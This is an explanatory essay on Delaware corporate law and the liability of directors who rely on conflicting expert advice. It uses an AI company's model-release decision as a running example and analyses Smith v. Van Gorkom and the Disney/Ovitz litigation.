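# Legal protection for directors relying on conflicting expert advice

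## What Delaware law asks of directors and how it protects them

Company directors decide on matters that few of them could judge alone, so they rely on executives, staff and outside experts. Delaware's corporation statute protects directors who do this in good faith, but it contains no rule for when the advisers disagree. An artificial intelligence developer can face such a disagreement whenever it decides whether to release a new model. Suppose executives tell the board that the model is safe, and the company's own safety researchers say it isn't. If the board follows one side and harm results, do the directors have to pay for it?

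Directors who receive conflicting expert advice are probably not liable if they heard both sides before deciding and honestly believed the experts they followed. Delaware judges look at how and why the directors reached their decision rather than which experts were right. Several rules end most lawsuits before a judge even looks closely at the directors' process or reasons. A plaintiff seeking damages from directors generally has to show bad faith or self-interest, which is much harder than showing that the board was mistaken or even careless.

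Delaware's rules matter far outside the state. Practical Law's *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) reports that most Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware, and courts elsewhere widely follow Delaware case law on directors. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware public benefit corporations, a type of company whose directors must balance other interests against stockholders' returns.

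### Care, loyalty and bad faith

Under section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do. Judges created most of the duties that come with this power. Practical Law explains that courts check first whether the statute, the charter and the bylaws allowed a board's act, and then whether the directors kept their duties to the company in doing it. A company cannot waive the second check unless a statute permits it. In a 2022 case, *Totta v. CCSB Financial*, the charter made the board's good-faith decisions on certain matters conclusive and binding, but the Court of Chancery, the trial court that hears most Delaware disputes over directors' duties, held that it could still review the directors' conduct. The court could presumably also review an AI developer's release decisions even if the company's charter declared them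 final.

Directors have two main duties. One, the duty of care, requires them to inform themselves of material information before they decide, and to act prudently. They need not read everything, but *The Delaware Way*, a guide to the law published by the state, says they should review what management gives them "critically and not accept it blindly". Courts consider how much time the directors had, what they read, how critically they read it and whether they sought expert advice. In the release example, a test result suggesting that the model could do serious damage is surely material, and a board that saw only the executives' summary may have missed something it needed. Hearing the researchers out does much to meet the duty, whichever side the board then takes.

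Directors breach the duty of care only if they are grossly negligent, so falling short of good practice is not enough. *The Delaware Way* describes gross negligence as a drastic departure from the conduct expected of a careful fiduciary, meaning someone who looks after another's interests. According to the guide, the standard is this lenient because rational stockholders would not want directors to avoid good-faith risks for fear that a judge might later call them careless.

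The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith and for the company, not for themselves. They may not cause the company to break the law to make a profit, and they must make a good-faith effort to see that it has policies for obeying the law. Bad faith means deliberate wrongdoing or conscious disregard of a known duty.

Gross negligence differs from bad faith in what the directors knew and intended. A board that approves a release after ten minutes' discussion, without asking whether anyone has tested the model, could be grossly negligent. Directors who know that the law forbids the release without further safeguards, and approve it anyway to get ahead of a competitor, are acting in bad faith, even if they have studied the tests for a week. The disagreement between executives and researchers is harder to classify. The directors have been told about the danger, but they may sincerely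 believe the people who told them that the warning was exaggerated. Being wrong about that isn't bad faith. Delaware law requires a good-faith effort, but "neither omniscience nor infallibility", in the words of Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that often defends boards.

### The business judgment rule

Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the company's interest. Unless the plaintiff rebuts this presumption, the decision stands, even if it turns out to have been unwise.

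A plaintiff can rebut the presumption of the business judgment rule by showing that a majority of the directors had a conflicting interest in the decision, that the board was grossly negligent in informing itself, or that it acted in bad faith. Later harm, such as a failed acquisition or a disaster caused by a model three months after release, is not enough to prove that the directors decided badly.

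Executives who recommend a release may own stock or expect bonuses that depend on it, which is a good reason for directors to question their advice. This stake does not by itself remove the presumption, because the test is whether a majority of the board has a conflict, and on many boards only one or two executives have seats. If a majority does have a conflict, the directors generally lose the presumption and must show that the transaction was entirely fair to the company.

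Choosing between two groups of advisers is a business judgment, so the presumption applies to it as it does to a choice between two factories, provided the board actually made a choice. If the directors never considered the question, a court has no judgment to defer to, and a plaintiff would have to frame the complaint as a failure of oversight.

### Section 141(e), phrase by phrase

The provision on reliance is a single sentence of about a hundred words in the Delaware Code.

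The sentence protects "a member of the board of directors", or a member of one of the board's committees, so the protection is personal. It depends on what each director relied on and believed, and a court could reach different answers about two directors who voted the same way. It also covers only what directors do "in the performance of such member's duties", not what an executive does as an executive. A chief executive who sits on the board might therefore be protected for voting but not for briefing the board beforehand.

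Such a member shall "be fully protected in relying in good faith". No cap or list of exceptions follows these words, but the director must actually rely on the advice and do so in good faith. That excludes a director who never read or heard the advice, or who knew it was wrong. In litigation over a Walt Disney executive's severance pay, the Delaware Supreme Court set out six ways a plaintiff can defeat the defense.

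Directors may rely on "the records of the corporation", which would include test logs and the minutes of a safety committee. They may also rely on "information, opinions, reports or statements", which is a wider category. The word "opinions" matters most for a release decision, because whether a model is safe enough is partly a matter of judgment. The advice must have been "presented to the corporation". This wording does not require the adviser to address the board in person, so an evaluation that staff wrote for management, and that management passed on to the directors, seems to qualify.

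The advice can come from the corporation's officers or employees, board committees, or "any other person". It must concern matters that the director "reasonably believes" are within that person's "professional or expert competence", and the company must have chosen the person "with reasonable care".

On a plain reading, the requirements of reasonable belief in an adviser's expertise and careful selection apply to outside advisers but not to officers and employees. The phrase "such other person's" refers back to "any other person", and the requirement of careful selection attaches to the same words. A board that relies on an outside testing laboratory must therefore meet both conditions, while the text imposes neither on a board that relies on its own head of product to interpret the same tests. This difference is rather odd, but it is probably smaller in practice, because directors who know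 that an officer doesn't understand the subject would have trouble claiming that they relied on that officer in good faith.

The sentence does not rank advisers who disagree, whether they are officers or employees, specialists or generalists, insiders or outsiders. It does not require directors to follow the majority or explain their choice. In the release example, the executives are officers and the researchers are employees, so on the text alone directors have the same claim to protection whichever group they rely on.

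This helps the directors, because an objection from one group does not cancel their right to rely on the other. But the directors knew what the researchers had told them when they chose to believe the executives, and a court can consider that in deciding whether their belief was honest. The disagreement therefore bears on whether they relied on the executives "in good faith", a term the statute does not define.

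### What an exculpation clause does

Section 102(b)(7) of the same statute lets a company add a clause to its charter that frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. These exculpation clauses are now standard at large public companies.

The statute limits these clauses in several ways, and the Delaware Supreme Court's *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021) quotes the main ones. A clause cannot cover breaches of the duty of loyalty, acts or omissions "not in good faith", intentional misconduct, knowing violations of the law, or transactions from which the director took an improper personal benefit. It covers only "monetary damages", so a court can still order a company to do something or to stop. It also covers only breaches of duties owed "to the corporation or its stockholders", so it gives directors no defense against a person whom the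 model injured, though such a person would ordinarily sue the company.

A plaintiff who seeks only money must allege something the clause does not cover against each director it protects, or the court will dismiss the claim against that director at the outset. The Delaware Supreme Court took this rule from its earlier *Cornerstone* decision. It also cited a Court of Chancery case in which the judge saw no substantial likelihood of liability if the directors' only failing was not becoming fully informed. In the case of the release, directors who skimmed the safety report and took the chief executive's word for the rest may well have breached their duty of care, but they would still owe the company no damages.

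An exculpation clause and section 141(e) overlap a good deal, and neither protects a director who acted in bad faith. The clause gives stronger protection against a claim for damages, because it applies even if the director relied on nobody. Section 141(e) still matters if the charter has no such clause or if the plaintiff wants a court order instead of money. Reliance under section 141(e) can also help rebut an accusation of bad faith, because the director can produce the report that persuaded them as evidence.

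### Oversight claims

Directors can also breach the duty of loyalty by failing to oversee the company. Lawyers call a claim of this kind a *Caremark* claim, after a 1996 decision of the Court of Chancery. According to Pierluigi Matera in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the plaintiff can claim either that the directors set up no system for reporting risks to them or that they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. Both forms require bad faith. Section 141(e) protects directors who trust management in good faith, so Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Steven Tian (2026) overstate the law in *Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door* when they conclude from past cases that a board "cannot simply trust management" on risks that could sink the company. Directors are in a weaker position once they receive a red flag, a warning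 so clear that ignoring it implies bad faith. In a release dispute, the plaintiff would argue that the researchers' objection was a red flag. *Caremark* claims seldom succeed. The judge who decided *Caremark* thought this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, according to *Duty of Oversight* (2026), and Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026) report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* that the court again found bad faith hard to plead in August 2026. Few claims reach trial. One against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell did, and when the trial ended in March 2026, a win for the directors was still highly probable, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026).

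### Derivative suits and the demand requirement

If a released model leads to fines, lawsuits and lost customers, the company bears the loss, and any claim against the directors belongs to the company. The board controls the company's claims, and directors are unlikely to sue themselves. Delaware therefore allows a derivative suit, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the investor who brought that recent case would receive none of the damages directly.

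Before bringing a derivative suit, a stockholder must either ask the board to bring the claim itself, a request lawyers call a demand, or show that asking would be futile. Bafus, Bretan and colleagues explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Endorses a New Three-Part Demand Futility Test* that the requirement exists because a decision to sue is normally a business judgment like any other, and a derivative suit takes that decision away from the directors.

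The current test comes from the *Zuckerberg* case. In 2016 Facebook's board approved a change to its stock that would have let Mark Zuckerberg sell most of his shares and keep voting control. Stockholders sued, and the company dropped the plan shortly before trial. By then it had spent more than $20 million on its defense, and it paid the plaintiffs' lawyers more than $68 million. A pension fund then brought a derivative suit to recover these costs from the directors. It made no demand on the board, arguing that one would have been futile, partly because the directors had been careless in approving the plan. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit, and the Supreme Court affirmed in September 2021.

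Savitt, McLeod and Reddy (2021), in *Delaware Supreme Court Announces New Demand Futility Test*, who had represented several of the directors, summarize what a stockholder must now show. For at least half of the current board, the complaint must contain specific facts indicating that the director

- received a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct,
- faces a substantial likelihood of liability on any of the claims, or
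- lacks independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such a likelihood.

An exculpation clause makes it much harder to show that demand is futile. According to Holland & Knight (2021), directors protected by such a clause do not face a substantial likelihood of liability for claims about care, so demand is not futile. For example, if a board of eight carelessly but honestly approved a release, the company's charter had such a clause, and no director benefited personally, none of them is likely to owe anything. The law therefore treats all eight as fit to decide whether the company should sue them. The Delaware Supreme Court reasoned that a remote threat of liability is too weak a reason to take control of the company's litigation away from its board.

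To get past this point with the same board, the stockholder would need specific facts about at least four directors before discovery, when the other side must hand over evidence. Plaintiffs often get their facts through section 220 of the statute, which lets stockholders inspect certain company books and records. They would hope to find documents such as minutes that record a safety researcher's objection and what the directors did about it.

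Stockholders who sue over their own losses, such as being paid too little for their shares in a merger, do not have to make a demand.

### The order of the questions in court

In a derivative suit for damages over a release decision, a court would take the questions roughly as follows.

1. Did the stockholder make a demand? If not, the complaint has to disqualify at least half of the current directors. Unless many of them gained personally from the release, or depend on someone who did, that means showing that they are likely to be liable.
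2. Does the charter contain an exculpation clause? If so, claims that the directors were careless drop out, including claims of gross negligence.
3. Do the specific facts in the complaint support an inference of bad faith or disloyalty? The researchers' warning counts here for the plaintiff. The executives' assurances, and the directors' reliance on them, count against.
4. If the suit survives, the parties exchange evidence and may go to trial. Only then does the court decide what the directors really knew and believed, and whether section 141(e) protects them.

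LexBlog describes a recent dismissal in which the court found that the exculpation clause had removed the care claims, leaving only a claim of bad-faith oversight. The court rejected both forms of that claim, so a majority of the directors faced no substantial likelihood of liability.

This list has no separate item for whether it was sensible to believe the executives over the researchers, which is probably the first question an outsider would ask. A court may never reach that question, which is probably one reason Delaware has so few decisions about directors who had to choose between advisers.

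### No Delaware ruling yet on AI

As of early December 2026, no Delaware court appears to have applied these rules to a board's oversight of AI risk. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) wrote in May, in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, that none had yet decided an oversight claim of that kind. In June, lawyers at the firm Akerman found no final Delaware decisions on failures of AI governance (*Operational AI Washing*, Law360).

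Two cases have come close to testing how directors' duties of oversight apply to AI. Law360 (2024) reported on a derivative suit accusing a telecommunications company of failing to stop its parent from gathering customer data to train AI. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit at the first step because the stockholder had not shown that a demand would be futile. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) reports that the same court has since ruled on inflated descriptions of a company's AI, but that was a fraud case, and fraud does not depend on directors' duties of oversight.

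The most recent candidate is *Rosen v. Pichai*, which an Alphabet stockholder filed in a federal court in California on November 11, 2026. The complaint accuses ten directors and three other executives of letting Google train its AI on pirated books, copied music and recorded voices. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* summarizes it as a claim that the board ignored red flags. Rijo reported that, as of late November, Alphabet had not responded and no court had ruled on the allegations. Even a ruling for the stockholder would come from outside Delaware's courts and concern copyright and privacy law rather than a dispute among a board's own advisers about whether a model was safe.

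## Trans Union: a sale approved on the chief executive's word

No court has ruled on a board's decision to release an AI model, but in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), often called the Trans Union case, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled on a board that had heard only one side of a disagreement among its company's managers. The chief executive of Trans Union, which mainly leased railcars, arranged to sell the company, and nearly all his senior managers objected when he told them. An hour later he put the sale to the board without mentioning their objections. The directors approved it, and the court held by three votes to two that they had been grossly negligent.

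### Where the $55 price came from

Jerome Van Gorkom had run Trans Union for more than 17 years and was close to the mandatory retirement age of 65. The company was collecting tax credits faster than it could use them. In the summer of 1980 its managers discussed several remedies, including a sale to a company with enough taxable income to use the credits.

The finance chief, Donald Romans, had done rough calculations for a leveraged buyout, in which the buyer borrows most of the price and repays the loan from the acquired company's cash. He told his colleagues that a buyout looked "very easy to do" at $50 a share and "very difficult" at $60. These figures showed what a buyer could finance, not what the company was worth. Van Gorkom said he would take $55 for his own 75,000 shares.

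He then asked the controller, Carl Peterson, to work out whether a buyer paying $55 could repay the debt within five years, and told him that nobody else on the staff should know. On September 13 he took the idea to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially, and proposed the $55 price himself. Within days Pritzker was ready to make the offer. According to the court, he insisted that the board decide by the evening of Sunday, September 21.

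### Two meetings on a Saturday

Van Gorkom called the senior managers together at 11 a.m. on September 20 and the board at noon. The court called the managers' reaction "completely negative". Only Peterson and the company's president, Bruce Chelberg, supported the deal, and both had known about it beforehand. Romans said the price was too low and criticized the timing. He also thought the terms would deter other bidders, because Trans Union could not seek competing offers and had to sell Pritzker a million new shares at $38. By then his department had made a second study, which gave a range of $55 to $65 for a leveraged buyout. Van Gorkom did not look at it or ask Romans to bring it to the board.

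Nine of the ten directors attended the noon meeting, which lasted about two hours. Van Gorkom spoke for twenty minutes. Copies of the merger agreement arrived too late for the directors to study, and Van Gorkom had not read the agreement either. The directors had no written summary of the terms and no document supporting the price. Van Gorkom did not tell them that he had suggested $55 to Pritzker, or how he had arrived at it.

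Romans told the directors that he had learned of the offer that morning and that his studies were not a valuation of the company. He said $55 was a fair price, but at the low end of the fair range. This was much milder than what he had told Van Gorkom an hour earlier, and a listener could easily have taken it for support.

The board approved the sale. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party he was hosting for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera. No director had read the agreement before he signed it.

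### Whether the directors knew that the managers objected

The court found that on September 20 the directors were unaware that Van Gorkom had "deliberately chosen to ignore" his senior managers' opinion of the price. This can have been true of only seven of the nine directors who voted, since the other two were Van Gorkom himself and Chelberg, who had sat through the managers' meeting.

After the company announced the deal, the head of its most profitable division warned Van Gorkom that fifteen key people would resign unless he called it off. Van Gorkom took the problem to Pritzker instead of the board, and negotiated changes to the agreement to calm the managers. On October 8 the directors approved the changes, again without seeing the text. It isn't clear from the opinion how much he told them about the revolt that day.

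The court mentions the managers' original objections in its account of a board meeting on January 26, 1981. By then stockholders had sued, and their vote on the merger was two weeks away. The directors reviewed the whole history and voted unanimously to go ahead. The court accepted that a board can sometimes cure an uninformed decision by reconsidering it properly, but held that this board could not, because the contract no longer allowed it to turn Pritzker down. On this reasoning, an AI company's board that hears its researchers' objections only after releasing a model's weights for anyone to download may also be too late to cure its decision, since it can't recall the copies.

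### Why section 141(e) did not protect them

The directors argued that they had relied on their officers. In 1985 section 141(e) was narrower than it is now, and its protection for relying on officers covered "books of accounts or reports". The court read "reports" fairly broadly, noting that earlier judges had included an officer's informal investigations, but it held that neither Van Gorkom's presentation nor Romans's qualified. Van Gorkom's lacked substance because he did not know the essential terms of the agreement he described. Romans had studied whether a buyer could finance the purchase, so his presentation was irrelevant to the board's decision on whether the price was fair.

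The mismatch in Romans's case could easily recur when a board decides whether to release an AI model. Suppose the head of security testing tells the directors that every attempt to steal the model's weights failed. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show that the model will refuse to help someone attack a power grid. Directors who treated it as a general assurance of safety would repeat the Trans Union board's mistake.

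The court added that a report must at least deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance". By blind it did not mean dishonest. Nobody had accused the directors of fraud, bad faith or self-dealing, and the court presumed that they had acted in good faith. Their reliance was blind because the circumstances called for questions that they failed to ask. They had received no notice of the subject and no documents, they had never before considered selling the company, and the buyer was pressing for an answer. Yet no director asked Romans

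- why he put $55 at the bottom of his range,
- what his study covered and why he had made it,
- whether the board could see it, or
- whether his department could assess the fairness of the price in the 36 hours that remained.

The court reasoned that if anyone had asked Romans, he would presumably have said that he and much of senior management considered the offer inadequate and badly timed. This part of the opinion bears most directly on split advice. The judges thought a few questions would have revealed the managers' opposition, and they counted the failure to discover it against the board.

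The Supreme Court did not hold that the directors had to agree with the managers, or that the managers were right about the price. It left the Court of Chancery to determine whether the company had been worth more than $55 a share. The directors could have relied on Van Gorkom's opinion of the price if he had reached it "on a sound basis". The Supreme Court did not require an outside valuation, and observed that insiders are often better placed than outsiders to gather the relevant information.

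The directors also argued that the offer was 48% above the last market price. The court thought this comparison proved little because the directors themselves believed that the market undervalued the company. Several of them also recalled a lawyer telling the meeting that they might be sued for refusing the offer and that the law did not require an outside opinion on fairness. The court agreed that no outside opinion was required, but said this gave the directors no information about the company's value.

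Today's section 141(e) is worded more broadly, so directors would have less trouble showing that they were allowed to rely on a spoken briefing or a lawyer's advice. They must still have relied on it in good faith, and a court could presumably still ask whether they did so blindly.

### The dissents and the later criticism

Two of the five judges thought the directors had done nothing wrong. Justice McNeilly, who wrote the longer dissent, complained that the majority opinion read like "an advocate's closing address to a hostile jury". The five directors who worked for Trans Union had been there for a combined 116 years. Four of the other five were chief executives of large companies, and one of those four had been involved in more than 30 takeovers. In the two months before the meeting, the board had reviewed a five-year forecast and a consultants' study of every subsidiary. McNeilly concluded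 that the directors knew the company "like the back of their hands" and could judge an offer immediately. The later search for buyers seemed to support their judgment. Trans Union's investment bank drew up a list of more than 150 possible buyers, and none of them made a firm offer above $55. Another bidder, the investment firm KKR, offered $60 in December but withdrew within hours.

McNeilly's argument is a strong answer to the charge that the directors could not judge a price. It is a weaker excuse for their ignorance of the managers' views, because the directors could not know from experience what had happened at a meeting an hour earlier. The argument would probably also be weaker for a board approving a new AI model, whose dangers may differ from those of every model the board has approved before.

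The managers were not neutral. Romans and others went on to work with KKR on a bid in which several of them would have taken part. Directors who knew of such an interest might reasonably have discounted the managers' complaints about the price, but the board had not heard those complaints and so could not assess them.

Most commentators disliked the ruling. The law professor Daniel Fischel called it "surely one of the worst decisions in the history of corporate law". Macey and Miller, in *Trans Union Reconsidered* (1988), quoted this verdict and agreed that the facts did not amount to gross negligence, since boards make many equally important decisions with less deliberation. They argued that the case was really about takeovers, and suggested that punishing this board gave future boards a reason to tell any bidder with a short deadline that they needed more time. They thought it "extremely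 unlikely" that judges would ever apply the ruling outside takeovers.

If they were right, the case has little to do with releasing AI models. But the court's reasoning about blind reliance applies even without a bidder, and a competitor's launch date can hurry a board much as Pritzker's deadline did. Another of their criticisms applies more strongly to AI companies. They expected boards to protect themselves by paying for expert opinions and recording long discussions, but not necessarily to make better decisions. An AI company could likewise commission many safety evaluations that its directors never question.

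The buyer's side has also disputed the facts. In *Roundtable Discussion* (Carney, Jacobs and colleagues, 2001), Jay Pritzker's brother Robert, who ran the family's holding company, said that the short timetable was entirely Van Gorkom's idea and that he had been told Trans Union's consultants had valued it at $55 a share. That would undermine the court's finding that no valuation existed. However, Robert Pritzker had not been present when Van Gorkom chose the price, was speaking two decades later, and admitted to assuming some of what he said about the consultants' work. The directors had conceded in the lawsuit that the consultants' study was not a valuation. Even Robert Pritzker thought Van Gorkom had been unfair to spring the deal on his managers.

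### The settlement and the 1986 law

The merger had closed in February 1981, so by 1985 the practical remedy was money. According to Macey and Miller, the parties settled for $23.5 million, of which the directors' insurance covered only $10 million. The buyers paid most of the rest. Robert Pritzker explained in Carney and colleagues that his family did not believe the directors had done anything wrong, and that an equal share of about $1.35 million would have bankrupted at least one of them. By his account, the family paid 90% of each share and the director gave the other 10%, about $135,000, to charity. Macey and Miller put the directors' own payments higher, at roughly $2.5 million in total, and reported that Van Gorkom paid on behalf of the five outside directors.

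The price of directors' liability insurance soared after the ruling, according to Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom*. In 1986 Delaware's legislature added section 102(b)(7) to the corporation statute, allowing companies to adopt exculpation clauses. The bill's official synopsis, reproduced in *Directors and Officers Liabilities and Indemnification* (1986), presents the change as a response to developments in the insurance market, and its opening lines do not blame the court.

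Today, directors who behaved like the Trans Union board would very probably pay nothing if their company's charter had such a clause. Open Casebook describes *Van Gorkom* as the only case in which Delaware courts made directors with no conflict of interest pay for a breach of the duty of care, and doubts that they would do so again on these facts, even without a clause. However, the legislature limited the remedy without changing the duty, so a court can still block a deal that an uninformed board approved.

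### When an officer keeps the disagreement from the board

Van Gorkom did not tell his directors about the managers' objections, the origin of the price, or KKR's $60 offer. He left the offer out of a board meeting on the afternoon it arrived because he regarded it as "dead". The seven directors he had not informed on September 20 might have argued that he alone was to blame, but they gave up that chance by defending themselves jointly with him. At a hearing, one of the judges asked their lawyer whether Van Gorkom and Chelberg were in a different position from the others. The lawyer thought not, and the Delaware Supreme Court treated all the directors alike. One director, who had been ill and missed both the September and October meetings, tried to separate his case from theirs after they had lost, but the court told him he was too late.

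Delaware's courts looked more closely at an executive's silence in *City of Fort Myers v. Haley* (2020). According to Justia's case summary, *City of Fort Myers General Employees' Pension Fund v. Haley*, John Haley was chairman and chief executive of the consulting firm Towers Watson and led its merger talks with a rival, Willis. After the companies announced their deal, a large Willis stockholder showed him a pay proposal for the merged company that could have raised his compensation fivefold. Haley did not tell his board about it. Towers stockholders were unhappy with the merger terms, so he renegotiated with Willis and got them a larger special dividend. The merger closed, and he became chief executive of the combined company with a pay package similar to the proposal.

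Towers stockholders sued, alleging that Haley had breached his duty of loyalty. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case, reasoning that a sensible director would not have thought the pay proposal significant. It also held that the stockholders had not alleged facts showing bad faith by the other directors. The Supreme Court disagreed about the proposal's significance and sent the case back. The directors might well have wanted to know that their negotiator stood to gain from completing the deal, even on poor terms.

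The test in *Haley* is therefore whether a reasonable director would have regarded the undisclosed fact as significant in evaluating the deal. The fact in that case was a personal interest, so the decision does not establish that an executive must pass on every colleague's contrary opinion. Nor does it address an executive who conceals the safety researchers' objection to a release but has nothing personal to gain from it. But officers owe the company duties of care and loyalty just as directors do, and a court would probably judge harshly an officer who knowingly kept such an objection from the board. An executive whose large bonus depended on the launch date would be in a worse position, and the board might need to know about the bonus too.

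Concealment of this kind can move the blame from the directors to the officer. The directors can show that they relied in good faith on what the officer told them, and an exculpation clause covers any carelessness in not finding out more. The officer has much less protection. Section 141(e) does not protect an executive who briefs the board. Wolters Kluwer's *Delaware corporations can now limit the liability of senior officers* explains that exculpation clauses could not cover officers for 35 years. They can now cover senior officers, but not for disloyalty or against claims brought by the company or on its behalf. If a release harms the company, an executive who carelessly misinformed the board could therefore owe damages, while the directors who carelessly believed the executive owe none.

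The directors would usually decide whether to bring that claim, and they might prefer to let the executive resign quietly. The Towers stockholders did not depend on the directors' decision, because they were suing over what they themselves had received in the merger.

### The rule for split advice

The rule to take from *Van Gorkom* for a board with divided advisers is that directors are not properly informed if they neither hear nor ask about a material disagreement they could have learned of. The Trans Union directors could plainly have learned of the managers' opposition, since Romans was in the room. Directors of an AI company could likewise learn of an objection written in the safety team's report, or one held by a head of research who was waiting outside to answer questions, but not one in a memo that an executive had deleted before they could learn of it. The disagreement must also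 matter to the decision. Directors need not track down every employee who would have worded the safety report differently, but a dispute over whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon would clearly matter.

The rule does not require directors to assume that their executives are lying. After *Haley*, though, the law firm Pillsbury advised boards to ask a deal's negotiators about conflicts of interest rather than rely on them to disclose any. It makes sense to ask about disagreements too, and doing so also improves the directors' legal position. If they ask whether any of the safety researchers oppose the release and an executive falsely answers no, they have informed themselves about as well as they could, and the fault lies mainly with the executive. If they never think to ask, they may have breached their duty of care, but an exculpation clause would spare them from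 paying damages. A board that suspects the researchers object, and avoids asking so it can later claim ignorance, takes a much greater risk, because a court could treat that as bad faith, which no exculpation clause covers.

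## Walt Disney: reliance on an expert and the six ways it can fail

The Trans Union directors agreed to a price without asking anyone to value the company. When Walt Disney hired a new president in 1995, a pay specialist did advise the board on his contract but never told it what dismissing him early would cost. The lawsuit over that omission lasted more than nine years and went to the Delaware Supreme Court twice. The court's first ruling lists six ways a plaintiff can defeat directors who say they relied on an expert.

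### The severance cost that nobody added up

Disney's chairman and chief executive, Michael Eisner, wanted to hire Michael Ovitz, an old friend and one of the most powerful talent agents in Hollywood. The five-year contract gave Ovitz $1 million a year, a discretionary bonus and options to buy five million Disney shares. Disney could dismiss him without compensation only for gross negligence or malfeasance. If it dismissed him early for any other reason, it would owe him the rest of his salary, plus $7.5 million for each remaining year and another $10 million, and he could exercise three million of the options immediately. The plaintiffs later argued that he stood to make more by losing the job quickly than by keeping it.

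Graef Crystal, an executive pay consultant, advised the board on Ovitz's contract. Ovitz left in December 1996, after about fourteen months. Stockholders brought a derivative suit and valued his severance at over $140 million, with about $39 million in cash and over $101 million in options. Crystal told the press that the amount was "shocking", that nobody had calculated it in advance and that he wished they had. The plaintiffs presented this as an admission that the board had never considered the cost.

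Chief Justice Veasey, in *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), held that Crystal's regret did not help the plaintiffs. They acknowledged that Crystal had advised the directors, so the court presumed that the directors had relied on him properly. What Crystal came to believe after Ovitz left could not rebut that presumption. His remarks also could not bind the directors, because they had used him to advise them before the decision, not to make admissions for them afterwards.

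The board of an AI developer could make the same argument if an outside testing laboratory said after an accident that it should have run one more test. The board could not make that argument about an objection its own safety researchers had raised before the vote.

Veasey still called the Disney suit "a close case" and thought the boards' handling of the contract and the termination had been casual, perhaps sloppy. The court upheld the dismissal of the suit but allowed the plaintiffs to file an amended complaint.

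### The six showings

If an expert advised the board, stockholders who bring a derivative suit over the duty of care must allege specific facts that would show, "for example", one of the following. The illustrations are invented, and most involve an outside laboratory that tests an AI model before release.

1. **The directors did not in fact rely on the expert.** They voted for the release on Monday, and the laboratory's report arrived on Wednesday.
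2. **They did not rely in good faith.** They knew that the laboratory had skipped half the tests, and cited its report anyway.
3. **They did not reasonably believe that the advice was within the expert's competence.** A firm that tests computer security told them that the model could not help anyone make a pathogen.
4. **The company chose the expert carelessly, and the directors were to blame.** They hired the first laboratory that promised to finish before the launch date, without asking whether it had ever tested a model.
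5. **The board failed to consider something so obvious that the failure was grossly negligent, whatever the expert did or didn't say.** The laboratory tested the model as a chatbot, the company was about to release it as an agent that could run programs on customers' computers, and no director asked about the difference.
6. **The decision was so unconscionable that it amounted to waste or fraud.** On a consultant's advice, the board gave the company's most valuable model to a friend of the chairman for nothing.

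The words "for example" leave room for other showings. Section 141(e) itself makes competence and careful selection conditions for relying on outside advisers. The list applies when the plaintiff has admitted that an expert was involved. Uebler's *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* (2010) explains that if the complaint doesn't mention an expert, the directors generally have to raise their reliance as a defense and present evidence of it at trial. A plaintiff might therefore prefer to describe the researchers' warning in detail and say little about the assurances on the other side.

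Veasey had only one expert to consider, and none of the six showings involves a second adviser who disagrees. A disagreement could help a plaintiff prove bad faith if the directors privately accepted the objection but cited the other expert's report as a pretext. It could also help prove that the board missed something obvious.

### A matter too obvious to miss

To succeed on obviousness, a plaintiff must show that the information was material, that the board could reasonably have obtained it, and that it was so obvious that failing to consider it was grossly negligent. On the facts alleged in 2000, the court thought the cost of dismissing Ovitz met the first two conditions, because the sum was very large and anyone could have estimated it from the contract with simple arithmetic.

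The Court of Chancery had reasoned that the cost could be left out because Crystal had not thought it critical. Veasey called this "inappropriately simplistic" at such an early stage of a case. Directors may have needed to consider a subject even if their expert did not raise it. But the Supreme Court still found no specific allegations to support any of the six showings. A fact can evidently be important and easy to find without being so obvious that only a grossly negligent board would miss it, and Veasey did not say how obvious it must be.

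In a release decision, a warning from the company's researchers would make it much easier to show that a danger was obvious. If nobody mentioned that the laboratory had tested the model only as a chatbot, the directors could argue that this gap in the testing was a technical point they had trusted the laboratory to notice. That argument fails if the researchers had described the gap in a memo to the board. The directors would then have to show that they had considered the memo.

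The directors would not have to show that they agreed with the researchers' memo. This ground for challenging their reliance requires a failure to consider something, so a board meets the legal requirement if it discusses the memo, hears the executives' answer and finds that answer convincing.

Showing that the board missed something obvious proves only gross negligence, and Disney's exculpation clause shielded its directors from damages for that. By the second appeal the plaintiffs were therefore no longer claiming damages directly for carelessness. They argued instead that because the directors had been careless, they had lost the presumption of the business judgment rule and had to prove that the contract and the payment were fair to Disney.

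### What the committee had known

After the plaintiffs rewrote their complaint, the Court of Chancery held a 37-day trial and found for the directors. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld that result in *In re The Walt Disney Company Derivative Litigation* (2006). By then the courts valued the severance at about $130 million.

The evidence at trial was more favorable to the directors than the allegations in the complaint. A four-member compensation committee was responsible for approving the contract, which it considered at a one-hour meeting along with other business. The members saw a summary of the terms but no draft of the contract. Crystal was available by telephone, but nobody called him. However, one member, Raymond Watson, had calculated what the options could be worth if Disney's share price rose by various amounts, and he explained his spreadsheets to the others. The summary showed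 that the cash part of the severance could come to about $40 million. The members also knew that Ovitz was giving up $150 million to $200 million in commissions at his agency and wanted protection if the new job went wrong, which is why an early dismissal cost so much.

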